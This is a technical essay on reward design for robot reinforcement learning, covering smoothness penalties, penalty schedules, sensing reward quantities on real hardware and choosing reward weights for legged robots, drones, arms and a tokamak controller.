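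On the real ANYmal, the policy sent its targets to the joint controllers without a filter. The robot climbed stairs and crossed obstacles, though the team capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second because the robot's terrain map was unreliable. The team reports no hardware measurements of torque or oscillation, so the evidence for smoothness is that the robot walked without a filter.

### Penalties that start small

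A robot trained with Rudin's reward might learn to stand still. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second, a motionless robot earns 0.37 for velocity and the full 0.5 for turning, or 0.87 out of 1.5. Perfect walking earns only 0.63 more, excluding the bonus for long steps.

Early in training, the robot may manage half the commanded speed, which earns 0.41 more than standing before penalties. If its clumsy movements incur penalties of 0.6, standing earns more overall. A skilled walk might incur only 0.3 and earn 0.33 more than standing after penalties, but a policy that has settled on standing never gets enough practice to learn it.

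Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, describe this problem on an earlier ANYmal. (Hwangbo had also led the work on the Hummingbird drone.) Low penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural motion, and high ones gave a robot that stood still. Their solution was to multiply every penalty by a factor k that starts at 0.3 and changes after each training iteration:

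new k = (old k)^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 brings it closer to 1, so the factor rises to 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The factor does not apply to the terms for following the velocity command, so the robot first learns to walk and then to walk economically. In the example above, a factor of 0.3 cuts the clumsy robot's penalty from 0.6 to 0.18, which makes trying to walk worthwhile.

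Hwangbo and colleagues chose the schedule's starting value by checking whether the robot failed to move during the first hundred iterations. They expect other gradual schedules to work about as well, but give no figures for training without a gradual schedule.

Later designers have tied the schedule to the robot's progress. *GeCCo* (2025) trains a legged robot to place its feet at chosen points, and multiplies the penalties by a factor that starts at zero and grows with the level of difficulty. The level rises when the robot completes at least ten stages in a run and falls when it completes fewer than five, so a robot that learns slowly gets more time than it would under a fixed schedule. But if oscillation learned early is hard to unlearn, as Mysore and colleagues suspected, penalties that start at zero may fail to remove it later.

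### The same penalties on the wrong motors

The walking reward of Hwangbo and colleagues has eight terms. Its smoothness term penalises the squared change in joint torque from one step to the next, whereas Rudin's penalises changes in the target angles. This makes the motor torques smoother and also keeps the policy within the range where the simulator is accurate. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs. The researchers could not model these actuators well by hand, so they trained a second network on measurements from the real joints to predict torque. That network may miss effects above about 100 hertz, and the penalty discourages the policy from relying on them.

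They also trained policies with two other motor models, one that assumed perfect motors and one built by hand from the motor's known physics. The rest of the training procedure, including the smoothness penalty, was the same. On the real robot, both policies shook the legs violently, and the robot fell before completing a step. The penalty produced smooth motion only when the simulated motors behaved like the real ones. This is some of the best evidence that a smoothness term cannot make up for a poor simulator.

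With the learned motor model, the policy followed random commands with an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller on the same robot. It also used less torque (8.23 against 11.7 newton-metres) and less mechanical power (78.1 against 97.3 watts). It was more efficient partly because it walked with straighter knees, which the older controller could not do without falling more often.

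Getting up after a fall required a different reward with eleven terms. The weight on changes in torque was 1/200 of its value for walking, presumably because rolling a 32-kilogram robot upright takes sudden effort. The penalty on joint speed applied only to fast movements, above 8 radians per second. This reward took about a week to tune, compared with about two days for the walking reward. Standing up was easy to reward, but hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and blows to fragile parts were difficult to express as penalties. The person tuning it also had no previous experience with real robots.

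### Short rewards for humanoids

Rewards for humanoids have often had even more terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, say these rewards usually have more than 20, including detailed rules for posture and foot placement. They argue that so many terms make tuning difficult and training brittle, and they use fewer than ten. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use seven to train a humanoid to reproduce recorded human movement.

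The table counts terms by purpose, with the two penalties on foot placement in the reward of Seo and colleagues counted separately.

| Reward | Task | Smoothness | Hardware protection | Style and posture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, walking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Rudin and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Seo and colleagues, walking | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

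The two new humanoid rewards are short compared with other humanoid rewards, but the rewards for the four-legged robots already had only eight or nine terms. Both humanoid rewards omit the penalties on torque and joint acceleration but keep the action-rate penalty.

Liao and colleagues could drop every style term because the robot imitates a recording of human motion. At each step, the reward compares the position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate of the robot's body parts with those in the recording. It scores each of the four comparisons with a bounded exponential and weights them equally. The only remaining penalties are for approaching joint limits, changes in the action and collisions between body parts. A designer no longer has to decide how high a foot should lift, but has to obtain human recordings and adapt them to the robot's proportions.

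In a second simulator, the policies trained with one set of settings completed all 25 recordings that the team selected, each several minutes long. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the team tested 29 difficult excerpts, including cartwheels, sprints and jumps with a full turn. The team did not test which of the three penalties were necessary.

There is a good physical reason to keep the action-rate penalty. Liao and colleagues deliberately made the joints soft. Each joint controller computes

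torque = k_p·(target angle − actual angle) − k_d·(joint speed)

and they chose the two gains so that a joint moving only its own motor would have a natural frequency of 10 hertz and heavy damping. By the standard formula for such a system, the joint follows about 80% of a 2-hertz swing in its target but only 9% of a 25-hertz one. Rapid jitter in the commands therefore barely moves the body, and so barely lowers the tracking reward, though the motor torque still swings back and forth. The drone's inertia had the same effect.

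Because of how the actions are scaled, a single weight also suits the whole body. An action of 1 shifts a joint's target just enough to change its torque by a quarter of that joint's maximum. The same change in action therefore commands a small change in torque at a weak wrist and a large one at a strong knee, in proportion to each joint's maximum.

Seo and colleagues have no recordings for ordinary walking, which is why more of their terms concern posture. They reward foot height and staying upright, and penalise unusual poses, crossed feet and feet that point in different directions. Other parts of the training do work that extra terms might have done:

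- A run ends when anything but a foot touches the ground, so there is no separate collision penalty.
- Mirror-image copies of the training data encourage a symmetrical walk.
- A fifth of the velocity commands are zero, which teaches the robot to stand still when told to instead of marching on the spot.
- Random pushes, delays, masses, friction and joint-controller gains make policies that depend on one exact simulation score badly.

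They also increase the penalties as the robot learns to stay upright longer. The same design worked for two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, and with three learning algorithms. Their graphs show how well the robots follow velocity commands, but the paper gives no measurements of jitter or energy use, so it is unclear how dropping the torque penalty affected them.

The two groups disagree about how much to randomise, and neither measures the difference it makes. Liao and colleagues push the robot and vary only friction, joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass, because they blame excessive randomisation for jittery, lower-quality motion in earlier work. Seo and colleagues used the same seven-term reward for copying recordings and report that also varying body mass and joint-controller gains made the real robot steadier.

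Other humanoid designs remove smoothness terms from the reward. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with limits on physical quantities, while Lipschitz-constrained policies are trained with a direct penalty on their sensitivity to observations.

### A lunar robot with no penalties

The simulated lunar robot of Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues keeps an action-rate term but turns it into a bonus, because their method would weaken an ordinary penalty whenever the robot broke a limit. The robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a six-joint arm on its back, and its smoothness bonus is

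(w_legs/12)·Σ exp(−|Δa_j|/σ) + (w_arm/6)·Σ exp(−|Δa_j|/σ)

where Δa_j is the change in the command to joint j. The first sum runs over the twelve leg joints and the second over the six arm joints, and σ sets how large a change counts as abrupt.

Dividing by the number of joints makes each bonus an average. With plain sums and equal weights, the legs would count twice as much as the arm only because they have twice as many joints. With averages, the designer sets the balance between legs and arm through the weights.

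Each joint has its own exponential, so a single leg joint can reduce the legs' bonus by at most a twelfth, however sharply its command changes. The controller therefore loses little reward for moving one knee sharply to catch a stumble, but it also loses little for letting one joint vibrate continuously, which is worse for the motor.

Even when penalties are rewritten as positive bonuses, the reward can favour standing still, because a motionless robot receives the full bonuses for smooth commands and low power. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues make the task easy at first instead of weakening these bonuses. Early targets lie close to the arm's starting position, and distant targets that the robot must walk to come later. The terrain becomes harder once the average position error falls below 15 centimetres.

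The reward also includes a stability bonus that accounts for lunar gravity. Moving the arm or a leg can accelerate the robot's body at about 0.5 metres per second squared, which tilts the combined pull of gravity and acceleration by 3 degrees on Earth but 17 degrees on the Moon. The bonus depends on how safely that pull points between the feet, and is zero unless at least three feet touch the ground. A trot earns no bonus because only two feet support the robot at a time, so the term should favour a slower walk that lifts one foot at a time.

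On easy terrain, the policy placed the arm's tip within 3.2 centimetres and 6.8 degrees of its target on average. In the steepest craters, the position error rose to 13 centimetres. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison, so only the argument about incentives supports the positive form.

### Robot arms that learn on the hardware

All the walking policies above learned in simulation, where violent early movements can't damage hardware. A reward penalty protects a real robot much less, because the policy starts out nearly random and has to make a bad movement before the penalty can discourage it.

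Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, trained a UR5, a six-joint industrial arm, to reach random points. They based the task on a standard simulated one whose reward penalizes both the distance to the target and the size of the action, but they dropped the action penalty.

When the untrained policy commanded joint positions directly, the arm moved violently and triggered emergency stops. The team therefore had the policy command joint speeds, capped at 0.3 radians per second, and limited acceleration to 1.4 radians per second squared. The policy acted every 40 milliseconds, so a joint's speed could change by at most 0.056 radians per second between actions, and going from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other took about eleven actions. With these limits, a policy that alternated between the two extreme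 commands could only make the arm tremble.

They also tried smoothing the position commands. One stage of smoothing still allowed abrupt movements, and two stages prevented them but made learning significantly worse. They attribute the worse learning to a less direct link between an action and the resulting movement, the same difficulty that filters caused on the drone. With speed commands, the arm learned to reach its targets in about three hours, including resets, and repeated runs gave similar results. The speed limit that provides this safety also keeps the arm slow, however skilled the policy becomes.

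Later experiments on the same task used the same approach. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the reward as −d + exp(−100d²), where d is the distance to the target in metres. The exponential term is 0.37 at 10 centimetres and 0.99 at 1 centimetre, so it rewards precision, but the reward still has no term for smoothness. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) reuses the task to test a newer learning algorithm on a real arm, with the same speed limit of 0.3 radians per second.

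*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotics Utilizing Local and Remote Computers* (2022) brings back a smoothness term for a harder version of the task, in which the arm uses five joints at up to 0.7 radians per second and finds its target through a camera. The reward penalizes both distance from the target and abrupt twisting of the joints. The speed limit and a box around the arm's workspace still guard against accidents during training, so the smoothness term only shapes how the arm moves within those limits.

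## What the reward must measure: knowledge of the state

In the CAPS paper, Mysore and colleagues object that reward engineering requires the designer to quantify smoothness in the reward, which may take information about the environment that is hard to get. Yet they also point out that the smoothness of actions depends only on the actions themselves. A designer therefore needs no extra sensors to reward smooth commands, but may need several to reward soft footsteps or a safe distance from people.

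| Quantity in the reward | In a simulator | On a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and their changes | exact | exact, because the software issues them |
| Joint angles, rotation rates | exact | sensor readings with some noise |
| True body speed | exact | an estimate, or outside cameras |
| Contact force | computed, sometimes wrongly | force sensors, which many robots lack |
| Position of an object, distance to a person | exact | cameras or other tracking equipment |

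Foot slip, the speed of a foot over the ground while the two touch, is especially awkward to measure because it requires knowing both the body's speed and whether the foot is in contact.

The objection is weak for the NF1 drone because every term in the Neuroflight and RE+AL rewards came from the gyroscope, the pilot's command or the motor commands. It matters more for walking robots, but mainly for terms other than smoothness. Four of the nine terms in Rudin's reward for ANYmal use body velocity or contact: following the commanded speed, bouncing, collisions and time in the air. The two smoothness terms use only joint readings and commands.

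### The previous command

An action-rate penalty is easy to compute, but some policies, such as Neuroflight's, do not receive their previous command as an input.

The earlier one-step example, with error e and action a, shows the cost of leaving out the previous command. If the penalty applies to the change from a previous action b, the reward is

−(e − a)² − λ(a − b)²

Its slope is now zero at

a = (e + λb)/(1 + λ)

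The best action is thus a weighted average of the error and the previous action. With e = λ = 1, it is 0.5 when b = 0 and 1 when b = 1. If the two values of b are equally likely and the policy cannot observe b, it must take the same action in both cases, and 0.75 gives the highest average reward.

| Previous action | Best action if b is observed | Its reward | Best action if b is hidden | Its reward |
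|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.125 |

The average reward falls from −0.25 to −0.375. When b = 1, the blind policy also moves the command from 1 to 0.75, although the command was already right. A critic that does not receive b has a similar problem. The same error and the same action of 0.75 give a reward of −0.625 in some cases and −0.125 in others, and without b this variation is indistinguishable from random noise.

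Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of the next state and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that observes a camera image but not its own velocity, so two identical images can lead to different next states. An action-rate penalty depends on the previous action, so it breaks the property for the reward even if the policy observes the physical state perfectly.

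The remedy is to add the missing history to the observation. Ahmed and colleagues append the last three actions, which a third-difference penalty requires, though a first-difference penalty would need only the last one.

In practice the omission is often harmless. In the one-step example, the average loss from not observing b is λ²·Var(b)/(1 + λ), where Var(b) is the variance in b that the rest of the observation leaves unexplained. The loss is small if the policy can infer its last command from the state, as the Crazyflie policy of Chen and colleagues probably could, or if its commands barely vary. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), the reward favours simple, compressible sequences of actions and so depends on many past actions, but giving the policy a memory of those actions made only minor differences on three tasks.

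### Information that only the simulator has

A simulator has to compute the position and velocity of every body, and the forces between them, to work out what happens next. The reward can use any of these already computed numbers, including those the real machine cannot sense, which researchers call *privileged information*.

A possible reply to the objection is that the controller needs the reward only during training. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, rely on this to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that confines hot, electrically charged gas (plasma) with magnetic fields. They wanted the plasma to keep a precise shape, which no sensor can measure directly. Conventional controllers estimate the shape from magnetic readings while the experiment runs. Tracey and colleagues instead trained a policy in a simulator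 that computes the shape, and rewarded the policy for matching the desired boundary at 32 points.

On TCV, a real tokamak in Switzerland, the policy receives the desired configuration and 92 raw readings: 34 from wire loops, 38 from magnetic probes, 19 coil currents and one difference between currents. It sets 19 voltages 10,000 times a second. During the experiment, it runs without a computed reward or a reconstruction of the plasma's shape. The critic is used only in training, so it can be a much more complex network than the policy, which has to run within a ten-thousandth of a second.

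The reply works only if the policy's inputs contain the information that matters. On the tokamak they do, because software can reconstruct the plasma's shape from the magnetic readings. But suppose a simulated robot loses reward for coming close to people, and the real robot has no sensor that detects them. Its policy, like the one that could not observe b, lacks the information it needs. It cannot avoid a particular person, and can at best learn to move cautiously everywhere.

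The policy's inputs are also limited to what the machine can measure. Earlier tokamak policies had a lasting error in the plasma current, so Tracey and colleagues added the running average of this error to the observation, much as a PID controller uses the sum of past errors. This considerably reduced the lasting error in simulation. They chose the plasma current for this treatment partly because it is easy to compute from the available measurements.

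### When the simulator is wrong

Privileged information is exact only with respect to the simulation. Tracey and colleagues made the reward for plasma shape stricter, so that only a perfect match earned the full reward and the reward fell to a tenth at half the previous error. They trained policies with the old and new rewards and tested them on TCV. In a separate task, they used a strict reward for the position of X-points, where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section is zero, and compared the resulting policy with one from earlier work.

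| Average error (cm) | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape, original reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Plasma shape, demanding reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |
| X-point position, earlier policy | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| X-point position, demanding reward | 0.27 | 1.74 |

The demanding reward halved the shape error in simulation but increased it by 24% on the real machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect the cause was the plasma's electrical resistance, which was near the edge of the range they had used in training. The error started low and grew during the experiment, which fits this explanation. But each policy was tested in only one experiment, so the difference could also be due to chance.

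The X-point result is more encouraging, but the improvement was roughly thirteenfold in simulation and only twofold on TCV. Better training software probably accounts for some of the improvement on TCV, since updated software alone had reduced the shape error there from 1.209 to 0.698 centimetres. The TCV run also ended early, when the plasma became unstable 0.58 seconds after the policy took over.

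A simulator can also report a quantity incorrectly even when the simulated motion looks reasonable. NVIDIA warns users of Isaac Gym, the simulator in which Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal, that its contact forces are unreliable on terrain built from triangles. The reported force can be far too small, or missing at some time steps. In a forum post, *Noisy net contact force on uneven mesh terrain*, a user reports getting noisy force values for a cube on such terrain, on both CPU and GPU.

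Errors like these matter for a reward based on time in the air. If the simulator misses a contact for one time step, a foot that never left the ground appears to have taken a very short step, and the robot loses reward for it. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, a list for its newer simulation software, some solver settings make the reported joint forces excessively high. A penalty on joint force would then discourage harmless movements. A designer can avoid this fault by changing the setting, but only if they know about it.

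Penalties on commands do not have this problem, because measuring commands does not involve the simulator. The penalties' effect can still depend on the simulated physics, as when the ANYmal robot shook violently after training with poor motor models.

### Measuring the reward on a real robot

A robot that learns or adapts on hardware cannot discard its reward, which has to come from measurements made while the robot moves.

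*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one of the first such cases, a small four-legged robot called Minitaur that learned to walk in about two hours without any simulator. Its reward at each step was

1.0·(distance moved forward) − 0.05·|second difference of the actions| − 0.5·|roll angle| − 1.0·(amount by which the front legs fold under the body)

The software computed the second term from the last three commands, and sensors on the robot supplied the third and fourth. Only the distance needed outside equipment, a motion capture system whose fixed cameras track the body. The objection therefore applied to the walking task but not to smoothness.

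Hardware delays and missing state information broke the Markov property and made learning significantly worse. The researchers therefore added the last five observations and actions to the 12 current readings. Each past step contained 12 readings and 8 commands, so the policy had 12 + 5 × 20 = 112 inputs. The policy reached 0.32 metres per second.

*Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) also takes Minitaur's walking speed from motion capture. The speed is an input to the controller as well as part of the reward, so the controller depends on the cameras even after training. Motion capture is accurate, but it requires a prepared room, which rules out learning outdoors.

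In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) used only onboard sensors so that they could train a 12-kilogram four-legged robot outdoors as well as indoors. They say one of the main challenges of such training is that the quantities in the reward may be unavailable or noisy. Adding up accelerometer readings gave a good estimate of speed for a few seconds before it drifted. Combining these readings with leg motion stopped most of the drift, but the estimate was then consistently too low. The robot had no contact sensors in its feet, so the researchers had to assume that all four feet were always on the ground.

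A biased speed estimate changes which behaviour earns the reward. In this design, the tracking reward is highest when the estimated speed equals the target. If the target is 0.5 metres per second and the estimate is 20% too low, the robot has to walk at 0.625 metres per second to get the full reward. Bohlinger and colleagues found that the jittery movements of early policies also disturbed the speed estimate and hurt learning, so they filtered the commands, and the robot learned to walk in eight minutes.

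Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, put the sensors on a second robot. An industrial arm held a 3.4-kilogram humanoid by elastic ropes over a treadmill, and a force sensor on the arm measured how hard the humanoid pulled. The treadmill adjusted its speed, v, to this force and to the lean of the humanoid's body, so v approximated the walking speed. The reward was exp(−100·(v − target)²). With a target of 0.15 metres per second, an error of 0.05 metres per second earns 0.78 and standing still earns 0.11. After 20 minutes of training on the treadmill, a policy trained in simulation walked about twice as fast as before.

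Hu and colleagues had to train a new critic for the real robot because the one used in simulation relied on inputs that the hardware could not supply. Giving a critic such privileged information is therefore a drawback if training later continues on the robot.

With the same equipment, the humanoid learned to swing on the ropes within 15 minutes, without any prior training in simulation. The software took the last 1,000 force readings, found the strongest frequency with a Fourier transform and rewarded a large swing at that frequency. The robot learned the task even though this reward depends on a long history of readings. The setup requires an arm strong enough to lift the robot and a task on which the arm or treadmill can measure performance.

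Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to do without any measurement of speed. Their reward uses only the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that combines accelerometers and gyroscopes. One term is

ā·(2ḡ − ā)/α²

where ā is the measured acceleration, ḡ the desired acceleration and α a fixed maximum. A robot that stands still has ā = 0 and earns nothing, and the term is largest when ā = ḡ. At a steady walk both are about zero, so a second term rewards holding the right speed, which the software estimates by adding up the accelerations. A further term penalises fast changes in the actions. The policy observes its previous action and the desired acceleration, which keeps the reward predictable from its inputs.

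In simulation, two humanoids learned to walk with about 13 minutes of data, after roughly 440 falls each, but the simulated IMU had no noise or bias. A constant acceleration error of only 0.05 metres per second squared would make the speed estimate wrong by 0.6 metres per second at the end of a 12-second run, more than the commanded speed of 0.5. Bohlinger and Peters expect errors to accumulate this way on a real robot but have not yet tried one. This is a serious gap because the four-legged robot showed drift within seconds.

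### Judging success from images

For a robot arm, the inaccessible quantity is often an object's position. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists how earlier researchers measured it: thermal cameras for liquids, motion capture for solid objects and an accelerometer for a door. Every new task needed new equipment. Singh, Yang and colleagues replaced the equipment with a classifier, a network that estimates from a camera image the probability that the task is complete. The logarithm of this probability can serve as the reward.

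A classifier trained on fixed examples does not work well, because the policy comes across unusual images that the classifier wrongly rates as successes, and then learns to produce more of them. Singh and colleagues added two safeguards. They used images from the robot's own attempts as examples of failure throughout training. At regular intervals, they also showed a person the new image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and asked whether it was one. They chose highly rated images because a policy can exploit only false successes.

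The researchers supplied 80 images of success for each of three tasks on a real arm. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Training time | Simple classifier | Failure images only | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
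| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

They also trained the arm to drape the cloth using a hand-written reward for moving the gripper to the right position, which is easy to measure. The gripper moved straight there, but the cloth did not end up over the box. A designer risks this kind of failure by rewarding an easily measured quantity in place of one that is inaccessible.

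The method requires someone who can arrange and photograph successful outcomes, answer questions during training and place a camera where the result is visible. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use more human help and solve harder tasks, such as fitting a timing belt and assembling a computer motherboard. They train a success classifier for each task, usually collect 20 to 30 demonstrations, and have an operator take over when the robot goes wrong. On most tasks, the robot succeeded nearly every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. *SLOPE* (2026) uses the same training procedure, but a person, rather than a classifier, judges whether the robot has succeeded.

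Other researchers try to avoid collecting examples for each task. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a reward learned from videos of people. In simulation, it closely followed a hand-written reward that used privileged information. On a real robot, it outperformed an earlier learned reward after 100 attempts. With so few attempts, noise or bias in the reward can significantly slow learning, so a learned reward has to be more accurate on a real robot than in a simulator that allows millions of attempts.

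*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that estimates a robot's progress on a scale from −100 to 100, based on video and a description of the goal. With this estimate as the only reward, robots starting from random movements reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, most of them simulated. When GPT-5 and Gemini models supplied the reward instead, robots reached that rate on 7 and 5 tasks, respectively. Those general-purpose models, which newer versions have since replaced, often gave high progress scores while the robot was failing. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from a reward that was too flat or noisy to learn from.

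This method also uses privileged information. To train the model, Schroeder and colleagues calculated progress in simulated videos from the exact distances between gripper, object and goal. Real videos do not include these distances, so they assumed that the expert in each video gets steadily closer to the goal. The method requires a large collection of videos (about 41,000), and its judgments still fail when the camera misses a brief event or part of an object is hidden from view.

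Most of the faults that smoothness terms are meant to prevent are brief or hidden. A photograph of a book on a shelf looks the same whether the arm that put it there moved gently or shook. Even video can fail to show the problem, as on NF1, where the on-board camera showed no shaking while the motors overheated. A robot that learns from images still needs a smoothness term computed from its own commands, or some other safeguard against rough motion.

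## What the designer must decide: knowledge of the right reward

A designer who can measure tracking error, motor current and wear still has to decide how much weight to give each in the reward. These weights depend on what the machine is for, so no sensor or simulator supplies them.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Let T again be a policy's return on the task alone and C its total penalty before weighting. At weight λ, policy 2 beats policy 1 when

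T₁ − T₂ < λ·(C₁ − C₂)

The weight is therefore the most task return the designer will give up to remove one unit of the penalised quantity.

The NF1 flights illustrate such trade-offs in physical units. On average, the CAPS policies had 5.08 degrees per second more error than the RE+AL policies and drew 1.00 amp less. Preferring CAPS to RE+AL makes sense only if saving an amp matters more than 5.08 degrees per second of accuracy. Compared with the PID controller, CAPS had 4.27 degrees per second more error and drew 3.21 amps less, or 1.33 degrees per second for each amp saved. A racing pilot might reject both trade-offs, while someone who wants long flights might accept both. Neuroflight had a larger error than RE+AL and drew nearly four times the current, so it is worse than RE+AL however the designer weights error and current.

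A weighted sum can't reach every compromise, however. Suppose training could produce three policies, and the designer wants the lowest value of error + λ·current:

| Policy | Error | Current | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.75 | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

Policy A is best when the weight λ is below 2/3, and policy C is best when λ is above 2/3. Policy B is a sensible compromise, but it is not best for any value of λ. A designer who raises λ in small steps sees no change until λ passes 2/3, when the best policy jumps from A to C, which is much less accurate. The designer could have obtained B by capping the current at 7.

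### Bryson's rule

Control engineers had the same problem before reinforcement learning. The linear-quadratic regulator, a classical method, computes the best controller for a linear model of a machine when the cost is a weighted sum of squares. To choose the weights, engineers often start from a rule of thumb named after the control theorist Arthur Bryson:

weight = 1/(largest acceptable value)²

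For the drone, suppose the largest acceptable rotation error is 10 degrees per second and the largest acceptable change in a motor level is 0.05 per step. The weights are then 1/10² = 0.01 and 1/0.05² = 400. The second is much larger mostly because the units differ. With these weights, an error of 10 degrees per second and a motor change of 0.05 each add a penalty of 1.

With these weights, changing all four motors by 0.3 adds a penalty of 4 × 400 × 0.09 = 144, the same as an error of 120 degrees per second on one axis. Under RE+AL's reward, the same change counted as much as an error of 90 degrees per second. The two are fairly close because RE+AL also divides each quantity by a range before combining them. Bounded exponentials involve a similar choice. In Rudin's walking reward, for example, the constant 0.25 is the square of an error of 0.5 metres per second.

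The rule lets the designer choose acceptable values instead of weights, which is easier only if the designer knows the machine. Mysore and colleagues had a value for error, since they considered anything under 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. The 0.05 for motor changes is invented. The real limit depends on how fast the motors heat up and cool down, and Koch didn't discover that his motors ran hot until he flew them. Mistakes in these values matter because halving an acceptable value quadruples the weight.

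Bryson's rule also does not guarantee that a quantity stays within its limit. In the earlier one-step problem, with a cost of q·(e − a)² + r·a², an acceptable leftover error of 0.1 and an acceptable action of 0.5 give q = 100 and r = 4. The best action is e/(1 + r/q). For an error of 1 this is 0.96, nearly twice the acceptable action, while the leftover error of 0.04 is well inside its limit.

Engineers therefore treat the rule as a first guess and adjust the weights after seeing the result. Each adjustment takes a computer a fraction of a second for a linear-quadratic regulator, but for NF1 it required a new training run, which could last for hours.

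### Whether the policy learns what the reward specifies

Mysore and colleagues' second objection to reward engineering is that even a designer who knows the right weights may not get the policy those weights imply. The training algorithm can only estimate a policy's true return, so they doubt that fine distinctions in a reward affect the learned policy, and they prefer to act on the policy directly.

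Their main evidence is *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), a study of PPO and related algorithms, which shift a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. It found three departures from theory: the objective these algorithms optimise in each round does not match the true reward landscape, the learned value function does not fit the true one, and the estimated direction of improvement correlates poorly with the true direction.

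Mysore and colleagues conflate the first two findings when they describe the objective as something the algorithm learns. PPO computes that objective by formula from recorded runs and uses the value function mostly to reduce noise, so a poor value function slows PPO down more than it misdirects it. The objection is stronger for TD3, where the policy follows the critic's slope directly. The reversing critic that Lee and colleagues measured on the pendulum is better evidence for the objection.

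A rough calculation indicates how small a reward term has to be before noise hides it. Suppose the return varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10, and someone compares the average returns of a smooth and a rough policy. For the difference to equal twice its standard error, the number of runs needed for each policy is

N = 8 × (10 / difference in return)²

| Difference due to the smoothness term | Runs needed for each policy |
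|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 80,000 |

The square in the formula also applies to training algorithms, although they do not compare whole runs this way, so a term with a fifth of the effect needs 25 times the data. Better value estimates reduce the noise, and halving the noise cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) restates the mismatch between theory and behaviour, and argues that more accurate value estimates greatly improve even the simplest algorithm of this family. Fast simulators also help, since one with 4,096 robots completes 80,000 runs in about twenty rounds.

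The objection is too strong as a general claim, because action-rate penalties of ordinary size affected the policies in the experiments on Hopper, the Crazyflie and the office fans. It is convincing for terms that are small compared with the rest of the reward, such as Neuroflight's smoothness penalty, which is a few points in a reward that also has penalties of a billion.

### Ignored penalties and motionless robots

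A penalty can be too light to have any effect, as the smallest action-rate weight was for the simulated walking character described earlier, or so heavy that the robot stands still, as Hwangbo and colleagues found with ANYmal.

A robot may learn to stand still for two reasons, which need different remedies. Standing may earn the highest return, in which case the reward weights are wrong. Or walking may earn more, but the robot never learns it because clumsy early attempts are penalized too heavily. A designer can tell these apart by first training a robot to walk without penalties, then continuing with the full penalties. If the robot keeps walking and its return stays above that of standing, the weights were acceptable and the original training failed to find walking.

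Raising the penalty gradually helps only with the second cause. Hwangbo and colleagues gave no figures for their schedule, but Ahn and colleagues have since tested one, with a smoothing penalty that acts on the policy's training loss instead of the reward. They compared a weight that rises steadily during training with two constant weights, one equal to its final value and one to half of that. The rising weight gave a higher return than either constant in five of six settings. The difference was largest on the four-legged Ant trained with SAC:

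| Weight on the smoothing penalty | Return | Oscillation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| Half, constant | 3,129 | 0.532 |
| Full, constant | 2,572 | 0.290 |
| Rising to full | 4,251 | 0.557 |

The constant half-strength penalty has the same average weight over training as the rising penalty, and a similar oscillation score here, so the timing probably accounts for the higher return. The same schedule might work less well in a reward, because the critic would have to keep relearning its estimates as the penalty grew. A penalty in the policy's loss does not change the reward.

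### Falling over to stop the losses

If the penalties outweigh the rest of the reward, the best policy may be to end the run. Suppose a robot loses 0.2 points per step on average while it stays upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying upright forever gives a return of −0.2/(1 − 0.99) = −20, while falling over at once gives −0.2. The designer would need to penalize a fall by more than 19.8 additional points to make staying upright better. Every increase in a smoothness weight raises this figure.

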